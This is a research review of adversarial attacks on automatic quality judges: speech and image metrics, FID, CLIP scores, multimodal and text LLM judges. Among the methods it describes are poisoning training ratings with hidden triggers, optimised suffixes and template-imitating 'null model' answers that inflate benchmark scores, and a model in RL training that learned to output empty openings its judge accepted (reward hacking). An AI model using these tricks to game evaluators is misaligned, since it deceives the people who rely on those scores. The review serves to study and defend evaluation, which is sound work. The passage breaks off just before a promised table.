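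Huang and Toda ran no listening test on these clips, so how low listeners would rate them is unknown. The evidence of damage is PESQ scores and their own inspection. There is some reason to trust PESQ here, because the search did not use it and so was not steered towards its errors. PESQ also had a correlation of 0.90 with listeners' ratings of individual clips from the quality-preserving attack.

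The quality-preserving attack lowered the score, but not without audible harm. Fourteen listeners rated ten clips of each kind from 1 to 5. Huang and Toda ran each attack with a higher and a lower penalty on changing the signal:

| Version of the clips | UTMOS score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Waveform attack, higher penalty | 3.12 | 3.61 |
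| Waveform attack, lower penalty | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Spectrogram attack, higher penalty | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| Spectrogram attack, lower penalty | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| Codec attack, higher penalty | 2.01 | 3.50 |
| Codec attack, lower penalty | 1.36 | 3.11 |

Listeners rated every attacked version clearly below the original, so they noticed every attack. But UTMOS overstated the loss of quality in the codec clips made with the lower penalty. Their UTMOS score fell by 2.94 points, while listeners' ratings fell by 1.35. UTMOS also scored these clips more than a point below the clips with random noise, although listeners rated them more than a point above.

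EnCodec may account for part of the quality loss that listeners heard, because the test included no clips that had passed through the codec without an attack.

The two aims probably had different outcomes because there are many more ways to spoil a recording than to preserve its quality. Nearly any large change makes speech worse, so a score-preserving search has many changes to try and needs to find only one bad recording that UTMOS overrates. A quality-preserving search is limited to the small set of changes that people don't hear as a loss of quality, and the numerical distance between two recordings doesn't reliably show whether people will hear a loss.

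The search may have been too weak. It ran for only 50 steps and had no fixed limit on loudness, which let the waveform attack fill the clip with noise at the first step. Lin and colleagues used such a limit when attacking DNSMOS and found changes that most listeners missed. These results don't show whether a similar attack on UTMOS would also succeed.

### One attacker against four predictors

In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) used the same kind of attacker against DNSMOS, UTMOS, NISQA and SSL-MOS to find out which was easiest to fool. SSL-MOS is a simple relative of UTMOS that puts one linear layer on top of a pretrained speech network.

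The attack is black-box and uses a small network that learns by trial and error. The network takes EnCodec's code for a clip and proposes one shift for each of the code's 128 channels, which stays the same throughout the clip. Alavi and Williamson scale the shifts to a fixed overall size, equal to half a standard deviation per channel, and use EnCodec to turn the shifted code back into sound. The network receives more reward when the predictor gives that sound a higher score.

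An attack on a clip counts as a success if it meets two conditions. The predicted score must rise by more than 0.3 points, and at least one of four independent measures must get worse by more than a set margin. The four are an estimate of intelligibility, the ratio of signal to distortion, the similarity of the spoken content to the original's, and the number of errors in an automatic transcript. Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers against each predictor and tested them on 500 clips:

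| Predictor | Average success rate | Best attacker's success rate | Average score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 92% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 25% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS (overall score) | 14% | 20% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 8% | 0.14 |

NISQA fails about 16 times as often as UTMOS. Alavi and Williamson note that a predictor's accuracy on familiar material does not indicate its place in this ranking. The lower places depend partly on the threshold chosen. UTMOS gained slightly more than DNSMOS on average but crossed the 0.3-point threshold less than half as often.

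The benchmark corrects two faults in how researchers usually measure such attacks. The first is comparing the attacked clip with the raw recording, which counts the codec's effect as part of the attack's. Passing a clip through EnCodec changes its score even without an attack, by an average of −0.10 points for SSL-MOS and +0.14 for NISQA. Alavi and Williamson therefore compare the attacked clip with the same clip passed through the codec without an attack.

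This correction lowered the success rate against DNSMOS from 18% to 14% and raised the rate against NISQA from 84% to 90%. The rates moved in opposite directions even though the codec raised the average score of both predictors, presumably because the codec's effect varies from clip to clip. For a version of SSL-MOS retrained to resist attacks, the codec alone added 0.95 points, and the correction cut the success rate from 31% to 8%.

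The second fault is relying on a single attacker. An attacker that learns by trial and error may get stuck. Attackers that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on 0 to 26% of clips against the same SSL-MOS model, so a researcher who trained only the least successful one would have declared the model safe. Alavi and Williamson therefore recommend reporting the predictor's worst result over several attackers. This result is still only a lower limit on the predictor's weakness, since another attacker might do better.

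Each of the five attackers on NISQA succeeded on 88 to 92% of clips, and each of the five on UTMOS succeeded on 4 to 8%, so the order of those two predictors in the table is very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of SSL-MOS and DNSMOS is much less certain.

Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, and their success rule is a loose substitute for one. It requires only one of the four measures to get worse, and a processed recording can match the original waveform less closely and still sound as good or better. In the successful attacks on SSL-MOS, intelligibility fell by 0.023, just over the margin of 0.02, and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 1.03 dB, just over the margin of 1 dB. Such clips may sound the same as before, in which case the higher score would still be unjustified. Without listeners, it is harder to rule out that some of NISQA's gains reflect better sound. Ochiai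 and colleagues' listeners heard no improvement after NISQA rose by up to two points, which makes this less likely, but that study used a different attack.

### Why UTMOS looks both fragile and robust

The 6% figure makes UTMOS look fairly safe, whereas Huang and Toda found it clearly vulnerable. Both results can hold because a predictor can miss some kinds of damage even if its score is hard to raise. Alavi and Williamson tested whether an attacker could push the score above its starting point. Huang and Toda's score-preserving attack began with clean speech that scored near the top of the scale and only had to keep the score from falling as the recording got worse.

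The attackers' access also differed. Huang and Toda used UTMOS's gradients and could change every audio sample in a clip, while Alavi and Williamson's attacker saw only scores and controlled 128 numbers.

Access to gradients makes a large difference in the other experiments too. Ochiai and colleagues used them to raise UTMOS by about half a point or more, even though their search also had to raise three other scores. Alavi and Williamson's white-box attack on SSL-MOS changed each sound sample by at most 0.002 and succeeded on 99.9% of clips. That rate is not strictly comparable with the black-box attacker's 21%, because the baseline for success differs, but the gap is very wide. The white-box attack also raised UTMOS scores by 0.80 points.

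UTMOS's low rate in the benchmark therefore measures its resistance to one mild attack. This may be useful to developers who train speech enhancers by reinforcement learning, which, like the attack, needs only the predictor's scores. However, an enhancer can alter sound in many more ways than the attack's 128 fixed shifts.

The evidence from speech fits a mixture of the two views on whether neural judges share one weakness. White-box attacks changed the scores of all five predictors (DNSMOS, UTMOS, NISQA, SCOREQ and SSL-MOS), but the size of the effect depends heavily on the predictor. NISQA was especially vulnerable under two quite different methods. Ochiai and colleagues' search maximised the average of four predictors' scores, which weighted them equally, and more than half of the total gain came from NISQA. Neither study explains why NISQA is so vulnerable.

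### Poisoned training ratings

An attacker can also tamper with a predictor before anyone uses it. In *EventTrojan*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied *data poisoning*, in which an attacker slips false examples into a shared training set so that the trained model reacts to a hidden trigger. They looked for triggers that occur without the attacker's help, because an attacker can't insert sounds into other people's calls.

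For online meetings, the trigger was the kind of dropout that happens when a network loses data. They inserted a silent gap of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds into the middle of the speech in 3% of the training clips and changed the ratings of those clips to 5. A meeting service using the resulting predictor would get excellent scores during dropouts and would not assign more bandwidth. For voice conversion contests, where systems make one speaker sound like another, the trigger was a target speaker's voice, which organisers publish in advance.

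Ren and colleagues poisoned NISQA and SSL-MOS on four datasets. The models scored 97 to 100% of the clips containing the trigger within 0.5 points of the attacker's target. The rate was 99 to 100% when the target was 1, so the attacker could lower scores as well as raise them. When the target was 5, the rate included some good clips that would have scored near 5 anyway. On clips without the trigger, the models' correlation with human ratings fell by at most 0.01, which is too small a drop to reveal the attack in routine validation.

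This experiment also had no listening test. One would add little to the dropout result, because a gap in the middle of a sentence is plainly audible and does not deserve a score of 5. The voice conversion result is less convincing without a listening test, since a converted voice may sound good.

The experiment shows that these models will learn to use a cue that predicts the ratings in their training data, even when listeners would hear that cue as a defect. The account of fragile features assumes the same behaviour, except that the cues get into the data by accident. Because the attacker plants this weakness, the experiment cannot show how fragile a predictor trained without tampering is.

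## Attack experiments on image metrics and multimodal judges

Researchers who attack image metrics rarely test the results on human viewers. In speech research, Huang and Toda, and separately Ochiai and colleagues, played altered speech to listeners. Most image studies instead limit how far each pixel may change, or compare the original and altered pictures with a simple formula such as SSIM. The lack of human testing hardly matters when an attack gives meaningless noise a top score, but it does matter when an attack lowers the score of a good photograph, because that result depends on people not seeing the change.

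### One step, many steps and universal patterns

The simplest gradient attack applies the linear argument to a real metric. The attacker computes the gradient of the score s at a picture x, keeps only the sign of each number in it, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the score:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇s(x))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for classifiers, raises or lowers every pixel value by a fixed amount, called the budget. With a budget of 10/255, each value changes by 10 steps on a scale of 255.

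The gradient at the original picture may no longer point the right way after such a move. An iterative attack therefore divides the budget into T smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(∇s(xₜ)))

Clipping keeps each value within ε of the original. With a budget of 10/255 and ten steps, each step changes a value by 1/255.

For a universal perturbation, the attacker looks for one pattern δ that raises the average score of n training pictures:

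maximise [s(x₁ + δ) + … + s(xₙ + δ)] / n, with no value of δ larger than ε

Antsiferova and colleagues learned such patterns in three ways. The crudest was to average the one-step changes for many pictures. They also treated the pattern as a set of trainable weights and adjusted it over batches of pictures. Finally, they trained a separate network to turn random noise into a pattern that raises the score.

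### Fifteen no-reference metrics

In their 2023 benchmark, Antsiferova and colleagues used nine attacks against 15 no-reference metrics, two of which were designed for video. Three attacks were universal, one took a single step and five were iterative. Two of the iterative attacks were designed to limit visible damage, one by holding the mean squared error fixed and the other by concentrating the changes in textured areas. To compare the metrics, the researchers rescaled the scores so that unattacked images scored between 0 and 1, then converted all the metrics' scores to a common distribution.

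Every metric's score rose on average. For eight of the metrics, the table below gives the mean gain over all nine attacks and the shift in scores under three of them. The shift is an energy distance, which measures how far apart the distributions of scores before and after the attack are. A minus sign means the average score fell.

| Metric | Mean gain, all attacks | Shift, trained universal pattern | Shift, one step | Shift, ten steps |
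|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | −0.390 | 0.499 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | −0.024 | 0.258 | 1.203 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 0.295 | 0.285 | 1.063 |
| HYPER-IQA | 0.232 | 0.072 | −0.406 | 1.366 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.398 | 0.836 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 0.605 | 0.266 | 1.514 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 1.151 | 0.306 | 2.054 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 1.705 | 0.682 | 3.344 |

Attacks raise FPR's score by an average of more than two and a half times the range of its unattacked scores. FPR estimates the features of an undamaged original and compares the picture with them. Antsiferova and colleagues suggest that this unusual design may explain its weakness.

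MANIQA's mean gain, the lowest in the benchmark, is misleading because the universal patterns lowered its scores, which offset the gains from other attacks. Under the ten-step attack, only the scores of FPR, VSFA and SPAQ shifted more. MANIQA may therefore be a reasonable choice for a contest in which entrants can only add a ready-made pattern, but the benchmark gives little reason to trust it as a training target, because training follows the metric's gradient, as the ten-step attack does.

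One full-sized step lowered HYPER-IQA's scores, but ten small steps within the same perturbation budget raised them sharply. The metric's response is evidently nonlinear within that budget, so the gradient at the original image soon becomes a poor predictor of how the score will change. A researcher who tried only the one-step attack might have concluded that HYPER-IQA was immune.

All five iterative attacks raised the scores of all 15 metrics, which fits the view that neural judges share one weakness. But the increases varied widely in size, as would be expected if the judges had different weaknesses.

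Antsiferova and colleagues measured damage to the attacked pictures with SSIM, mean squared error and PSNR, a rescaled version of mean squared error, but did not study how the pictures looked to people. This omission is not very serious for score-raising attacks, because a pattern of small changes computed from a metric's gradient is unlikely to improve a photograph. They mention a 2022 attack that involved people directly, but its developers tested it on only four metrics and 12 pictures. The benchmark has an online leaderboard that accepts new metrics, so the ranking may have changed since 2023.

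### Why resizing and cropping may help

Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that the more robust metrics tended to crop or resize their input. NIMA and RANK-IQA resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and MANIQA takes a crop of that size.

Resizing or cropping the image could plausibly weaken an attack. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next partly cancels out. Cropping discards every change outside the window, and if the window moves, it also shifts a universal pattern away from the position the attacker computed it for. But an attacker can allow for either step by computing the gradient through it.

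The benchmark can't separate these effects from other differences between the metrics. SPAQ also crops its input, but its mean gain was the fourth highest. META-IQA neither crops nor resizes, and its mean gain of 0.241 was the fifth lowest.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested cropping more directly in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, where they attacked a model that scores pictures out of 100. Random cropping cut the attack's average score gain from 13.6 points to 4.5. When they included such distortions in the attack's optimisation, the gain under cropping rose back to 12.4 points.

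### Full-reference metrics

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether having the original image to compare with protects a full-reference metric from attack. They used the human judgments that Zhang and colleagues had gathered for LPIPS, in which people chose which of two distorted versions of a patch was closer to the original. They kept the 12,227 samples on which all the raters agreed, then altered the version that the metric rated closer until the metric rated the other one closer.

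This is a quality-preserving attack on a comparison, and it succeeds if it reverses the metric's ranking. This criterion also avoids comparing raw scores across metrics, where a 10% change in one metric's score may mean something quite different from a 10% change in another's.

The table shows how often each metric agreed with people before the attacks and, for the samples where it agreed, the share of its choices that two attacks flipped. The iterative attack took up to 30 small steps and could change each pixel value by about 4/255. The one-pixel attack changed a single pixel, chosen by an evolutionary search that needs only the metric's output.

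| Metric | Agreement with people | Flipped by iterative attack | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG version | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

The first two metrics are fixed formulas and the rest use neural networks. Even pixel distance flipped in 24% of cases, because the altered patch really had moved further from the reference and, in some samples, the two versions were nearly tied. Some flips among the neural metrics probably have the same cause. But near ties cannot explain most of them, because the iterative attack flipped LPIPS three to four times as often as pixel distance.

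LPIPS and DISTS both compare features inside a neural network and agreed with people about equally often, but the iterative attack flipped DISTS's choices far less often. An accurate metric therefore doesn't have to be highly vulnerable to this kind of attack. DISTS compares summary measures of the whole patch instead of matching features position by position, and it smooths those features. This may make it harder for many small changes to add up. But altering one pixel flipped two thirds of DISTS's choices, so its advantage doesn't extend to every attack.

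Ghildyal and Liu relied on the average size of the pixel changes and their own inspection to judge whether their attacks were visible, and ran no new test with viewers. For the iterative attack on LPIPS, the typical change was about 1 step on the scale of 255, which few people would be likely to see. They also consider the one-pixel attack imperceptible, but that assumption is shakier. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels, so turning one pixel from black to white produces a root-mean-square change of about 4 steps. This is larger than the average change in any of the iterative attacks, and it is concentrated in a single dot.

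*R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a more robust version of LPIPS and notes that metrics built on deep features inherit the networks' sensitivity to attack as well as their strengths. This fits the account of fragile features, since LPIPS may react to details that helped its network classify photographs but people do not notice.

### Measures that compare whole sets of pictures

Developers of image generators often want one score for a generator instead of a score for each picture. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, call the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) the most widely used measure of this kind. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists for a set of real pictures (r) and a set of generated ones (g):

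FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID is not fitted to human ratings, so it is a neural judge but not strictly a learned metric.

The FID formula compares only means and covariances, so it can miss differences between sets of images even when no one attacks the network. Vashist and colleagues drew two plainly different sets of five points with the same mean and covariance, and the Fréchet distance between them was zero. They also compared 10,000 real photographs, less than 1% of a standard training collection, with the full collection and obtained an FID of 4.13. A developer would normally read that score as very strong performance, but a generator that reproduced only those photographs would miss most of the collection's variety.

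Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, attacked the Inception network used to compute FID, both to raise the score and to lower it. They first changed real photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel value, choosing the changes that moved each photograph's Inception features as far as possible. The FID between the photographs and their altered copies rose from 0 to about 7,900. They then adjusted random noise images until each one's features matched those of a real photograph. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05.

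For comparison, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real photographs held out from the reference set. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one for the noise images, because each noise image copied the features of a particular reference photograph. Even so, noise should not get a nearly perfect score, and that can be established without human viewers. The claim about the altered photographs, however, depends on the changes being invisible, which Alfarra and colleagues support only with the pixel limit and examples.

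A single fixed pattern can also improve FID. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze a generator and learned one perturbation to add to all its pictures, solely to lower FID. The score improved from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern added visible fine-grained artifacts. The evidence of damage is again example pictures rather than ratings, but the artifacts are so plain in the examples that the lower score hardly reflects better pictures.

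FID can fall without any change to the pixels. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that choosing which of a generator's images to include can reduce FID drastically, with no obvious visual improvement. FID therefore has at least two separate faults. An attacker can manipulate the features its network extracts, and its summary of those features discards most of what distinguishes one set of images from another. Replacing Inception with a more robust network would address only the first fault.

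### Scores for matching a caption

Users of text-to-image systems also care whether the picture shows what they asked for. CLIPScore measures this with CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It can reach 1 in principle, but *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even well-matched pairs usually score no more than about 0.3. CLIP places picture and text vectors in somewhat separate regions, which leaves a wide range of higher scores that natural pictures hardly ever reach.

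Chen and colleagues used this unoccupied range by following CLIP's gradient to alter a picture of sunflowers until it matched the titles and artists of ten famous artworks at once. They also penalised uneven scores, so that matching one title very well wouldn't be enough. The resulting picture had an average score of about 0.66, roughly twice what a genuine match receives. In further tests with 25 to 100 everyday categories, the average gain was 27.3%.

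The researchers limited the range of pixel values but not the size of the change, and they judged the pictures' appearance by eye. The central finding still holds, because one picture cannot match ten different paintings better than the paintings themselves do. Converting the altered pictures to greyscale sharply lowered their scores, so the gains seem to depend on colour patterns rather than on shapes that a viewer would recognise as the artworks.

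*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) attacked CLIP scores in a test of photo editing, under a strict limit of 2/255 per pixel value. The attack raised the scores of bad pictures and lowered those of good ones. Standard CLIP then scored unedited photographs, and even noise images, above the results of Imagic, a leading editing model at the time. Part of this reversal comes from lowering the good pictures' scores, which is fair only if the changes to those pictures are invisible. At 2/255 they probably are, but the pixel limit is the only evidence for this.

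### Multimodal models as judges

Language models that accept pictures can replace CLIP for this task. Wang and colleagues built a framework called RobustMLLMJudge to test how easily altering a picture can raise the score such a model gives it. They used two small open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, to judge 750 pictures that DALL-E 3 had generated from written prompts.

The judges scored each picture under three kinds of protocol:

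- **Token probability.** VQAScore asks the model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score.
- **Decomposition.** DSG and TIFA break the prompt into questions about objects, attributes and relations, then combine the answers. DSG asks only yes-or-no questions, while TIFA also includes multiple-choice ones.
- **Written rating.** VIEScore, T2I-CompBench++ and a prompt by Hwang and colleagues ask the model to state a number, sometimes with reasons.

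The strongest attack simultaneously pushes the model towards answering "yes" to simple questions about the prompt's contents and moves the model's internal representation of the picture towards the average for high-scoring pictures. It uses the model's gradients over 100 steps and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

The next table gives average scores out of 100 before and after this attack. The percentages show each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 80 to 90 is 50%, because the score could have risen by at most 20 points.

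| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5 | Room used | Qwen2.5-VL | Room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.0 → 98.6 | 96% | 75.4 → 89.0 | 55% |
| DSG | 87.4 → 98.1 | 85% | 82.4 → 96.6 | 81% |
| TIFA | 84.8 → 94.0 | 60% | 87.8 → 96.6 | 72% |
| VIEScore | 89.2 → 89.9 | 7% | 82.0 → 93.2 | 62% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 84.3 → 88.3 | 26% | 83.4 → 94.6 | 67% |
| Hwang and colleagues' prompt | 84.8 → 88.3 | 23% | 81.0 → 94.0 | 68% |

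Wang and colleagues did not have people rate the altered pictures and relied on the pixel limit instead. The limit is better evidence here than it would be for a score of visual quality, because these methods mainly measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Changing each pixel value by about 3% of its range can hardly add a missing dog or turn a red car blue. Random noise moved none of the scores by more than 0.8 points, so the gains come from the specific changes chosen, not from altering the pictures in general.

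On LLaVA-1.5, the same altered pictures raised VQAScore by 35.6 points and VIEScore by only 0.7. A ceiling effect explains only part of this difference. VIEScore started at 89.2, so it could rise by at most 10.8 points, but DSG started almost as high, at 87.4, and the attack raised it by 85% of the possible gain.

The protocol probably matters as well. VQAScore uses a probability, which can rise a little with every step of the search, whereas a written rating changes only when the model outputs a different number. Wang and colleagues also derived the attack's questions from VQAScore and DSG, so it should work best on those two methods, and on LLaVA-1.5 it does. But the protocol can't be the whole explanation either, because the attack raised Qwen2.5-VL's VIEScore by 11.2 points under the same rating instructions.

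LLaVA-1.5's written ratings barely respond to the picture. Blurring the pictures raised its VIEScore by only 0.1 points but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by 7.2. When Wang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 towards stating a top score instead of answering "yes", its VIEScore still rose by only 0.6 points. This small gain seems to reflect general insensitivity more than resistance to attack. Qwen2.5-VL judges blur better, but its written ratings are easier to manipulate.

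Most of the other attacks in the framework were much weaker. The main exception adjusted the picture to make the model more likely to produce the text of the prompt, which raised VQAScore by 16.8 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 on Qwen2.5-VL. Writing the prompt across the picture in translucent letters raised LLaVA-1.5's VQAScore by 7.9 points, apparently because the model read the words and treated them as evidence of a match. This changed every other score by about one point or less. Three methods adapted from earlier attacks on multimodal models changed no score by more than 1.7 points, and many of those changes were decreases, so a test with only these methods would have made both models look robust. These methods are designed to make a picture resemble a target text or image, not to raise a judge's score.

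## Attack experiments on text metrics and language-model judges

The size of an edit to a text is a poor guide to its effect on quality, so researchers who attack text metrics need other evidence of that effect. The first experiments targeted translation metrics, and later ones targeted language models that grade or compare answers.

### Three failures of translation metrics

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, three metrics that compare a machine translation with a human reference. BLEURT and COMET learned from human ratings, while BERTScore uses no ratings and matches words by the similarity of the vectors a language model assigns to them.

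Huang and Baldwin ran four search programs on 19,000 German-to-English translations, three that edited words and one that edited characters. An edit qualified if it lowered the score by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less fluent, as measured by a language model. The strongest program, which masks words and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, found a qualifying edit for over 98% of translations under BERTScore and BLEURT, but for about 20% under COMET. Deleting words worked better against COMET, producing qualifying edits for about half of the translations. Character changes worked on 7 to 18% of translations, depending on the metric and the year of the data.

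To find out how much worse the edits had made the translations, Huang and Baldwin asked people to rate how well the original and edited versions preserved the reference's meaning, and obtained 2,800 ratings of each kind. In one example, the edit changed "a large pot" to "a large casserole". COMET's score fell by 2.4 standard deviations, but people's rating fell by just under one. Huang and Baldwin call this over-penalising. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search program they tested, the metric's score fell significantly more than people's ratings. The search had kept only edits that caused a large drop in the score, which makes this result more likely. The result shows that edits of this kind are easy to find, but not that the metrics overreact to ordinary edits.

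The same metrics can also be too insensitive to serious errors. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) gave each metric a reference sentence and two candidates. One candidate was a paraphrase of the reference. The other copied the reference almost word for word but contained a serious error, such as "$814 billion" instead of "$100 billion". A good metric should score the paraphrase higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Over all types of error, COMET was correct in 67% of cases, BERTScore in 65% and BLEURT in 75%. Most of the standard metrics did worst on changed names, numbers and pronouns, with accuracies of roughly 29 to 70%. BLEURT and COMET were much better at detecting missing words, added words and scrambled word order.

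This test needs no human raters, because a sentence with the wrong number is a worse translation by any standard. But the result depends heavily on the test's design. Chen and Eger note that most recent metrics scored above 95% in another study. That study compared a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so it didn't test whether metrics score familiar wording above correct meaning.

Chen and Eger also built metrics from models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These metrics chose correctly in over 90% of cases involving content errors, but their correlation with human ratings of ordinary translations was only about 0.45, compared with about 0.7 for COMET and BLEURT. How well a metric detects serious errors is therefore partly independent of how well it agrees with people on ordinary translations.

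Over-penalising a change, missing an error and inflating a score are different failures. Over-penalising resembles a quality-preserving attack, except that people may see a small loss of quality. Missing an error resembles a score-preserving attack, because the text gets worse while its score stays high. Inflation corresponds to a score-raising attack, and researchers have found it in BLEURT by training translation systems to maximise its score. A metric that reacts mainly to wording could show the first two failures together, by penalising an unusual synonym too much and a wrong digit too little.

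### A short phrase that raises any score

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a universal phrase that raises a judge's score when added to the end of any text. Their main target was FlanT5-xl, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They used a greedy search, which builds the phrase one word at a time by trying each word in a large English vocabulary and keeping the one that raises the average score most. The search used only 40 news summaries and 24 chatbot replies, and they tested the resulting phrases on texts from other articles and conversations.

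In absolute scoring, the judge rated each text from 1 to 5. In comparative scoring, it estimated the probability that one text was better than another, averaged over both orders of presentation. The table shows the effect of adding a four-word phrase, with a separate phrase for each task, criterion and scoring method.

| Task and criterion | Absolute score | Chance of beating a rival |
|---|---|---|
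| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency with the article | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Dialogue, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

The two columns use different scales, so Raina and colleagues also compared ranks. Each article had 16 summaries, so the average rank was 8.5 before the attack. The phrase for overall quality moved the altered summary to an average rank of 1.03 under absolute scoring, which is almost always first place, but only to 7.96 under comparative scoring.

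There was no reading test, but this hardly matters because adding a few unrelated words can't turn a mediocre summary into a nearly perfect one. A direct attack on a larger judge, Llama2-7B, also succeeded under absolute scoring, and phrases learned on FlanT5-xl raised the scores given by some other judges. Such phrases had much less effect on UniEval, a metric trained specifically to assess summaries, although its fluency score was somewhat vulnerable. This difference supports the view that a judge's design and training affect how vulnerable it is.

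### Is comparison safer than scoring?

FlanT5-xl's absolute scores for the overall quality of summaries had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 when it made comparisons. The comparative judge may therefore have resisted the attack because it was more accurate. But accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because the correlations for the continuity of dialogue were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.44, and the attack phrase still had a much larger effect on absolute scores.

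Raina and colleagues suggest that a comparative judge is harder to attack because the phrase must work whatever the other text is. They also considered whether order contributes, since the phrase must push the judge towards answering "A" when the altered text comes first and "B" when it comes second. When they fixed the altered text in one position and searched again, the attack became only slightly stronger, if at all, so these competing demands explain little of the resistance. A greedy search can also miss phrases that work only as a whole, so a better search might have found stronger attacks on the comparative judge.

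In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the two answers separately. The result was similar for four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

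A flip in this experiment is a change in the judge's preference, which may not be a mistake, because people did not check whether the rewrites had left quality unchanged. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking judges to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. Both answers in each pair followed every instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave both answers the same absolute score in 85 to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons, and their choices tended to favour the answer with the irrelevant style.

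The two studies are compatible. A judge comparing two similar answers must choose one, so a slight preference for a confident tone can decide the outcome. On a coarse scale, both answers receive the same mark, which hides the preference. An optimised phrase is a different kind of attack that can push an absolute score to the top of the scale. Comparative scoring therefore seems to offer some protection against such phrases, but it makes small biases matter more.

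### A constant answer that wins comparisons

Comparative scoring failed against another attack. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that returns the same text for every question. One of their targets was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers. The benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

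Constant answers containing only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. But a text that imitated the layout of the judge's form won 76.8% of the time. The imitation made the judge misidentify which parts of the page were the instruction and the answers, so it no longer compared the real answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues then added a prefix optimised by repeatedly querying the judge, which raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified model on the leaderboard had a win rate of 57.5% at the time.

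They optimised the prefix on other, public instructions, so the attack didn't depend on seeing the test questions. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another comparative benchmark, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which uses absolute scores. A fixed text can't be the best answer to hundreds of different questions, so no human check is needed to show that these scores are wrong.

The attack's raw win rate was 76.9%. Length control, which corrects for the known bias toward longer answers, raised it further because the attack didn't use that bias and its constant text was short.

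The null model interfered with how the judge read the whole page, not with the comparison itself. Raina and colleagues' phrase, by contrast, had to make a text look better than its rival. An optimised string without the imitation layout was ineffective against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which suggests that the null model worked mainly by confusing the judge about the page's layout.

### Empty answers marked as correct

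Giving a judge the correct answer, so that it only has to check whether a response matches, does not always make it harder to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident while training a language model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received a question, the reference answer and the model's response, and output yes or no. The model received a reward for each "yes".

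As the training run collapsed, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour. The researchers read the responses and found only generic phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, yet the judge still marked them correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on the errors of automatic checkers, reports that by the end 94% of the outputs consisted of one such phrase.

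This attack arose during training, without anyone designing it, because the judge rewarded short openings as much as correct solutions and the openings were much easier to produce.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer. Some were blanks or punctuation marks, and the others were generic openings in several languages. The table shows the average false positive rate, which is the percentage of these responses that a judge accepted as correct.

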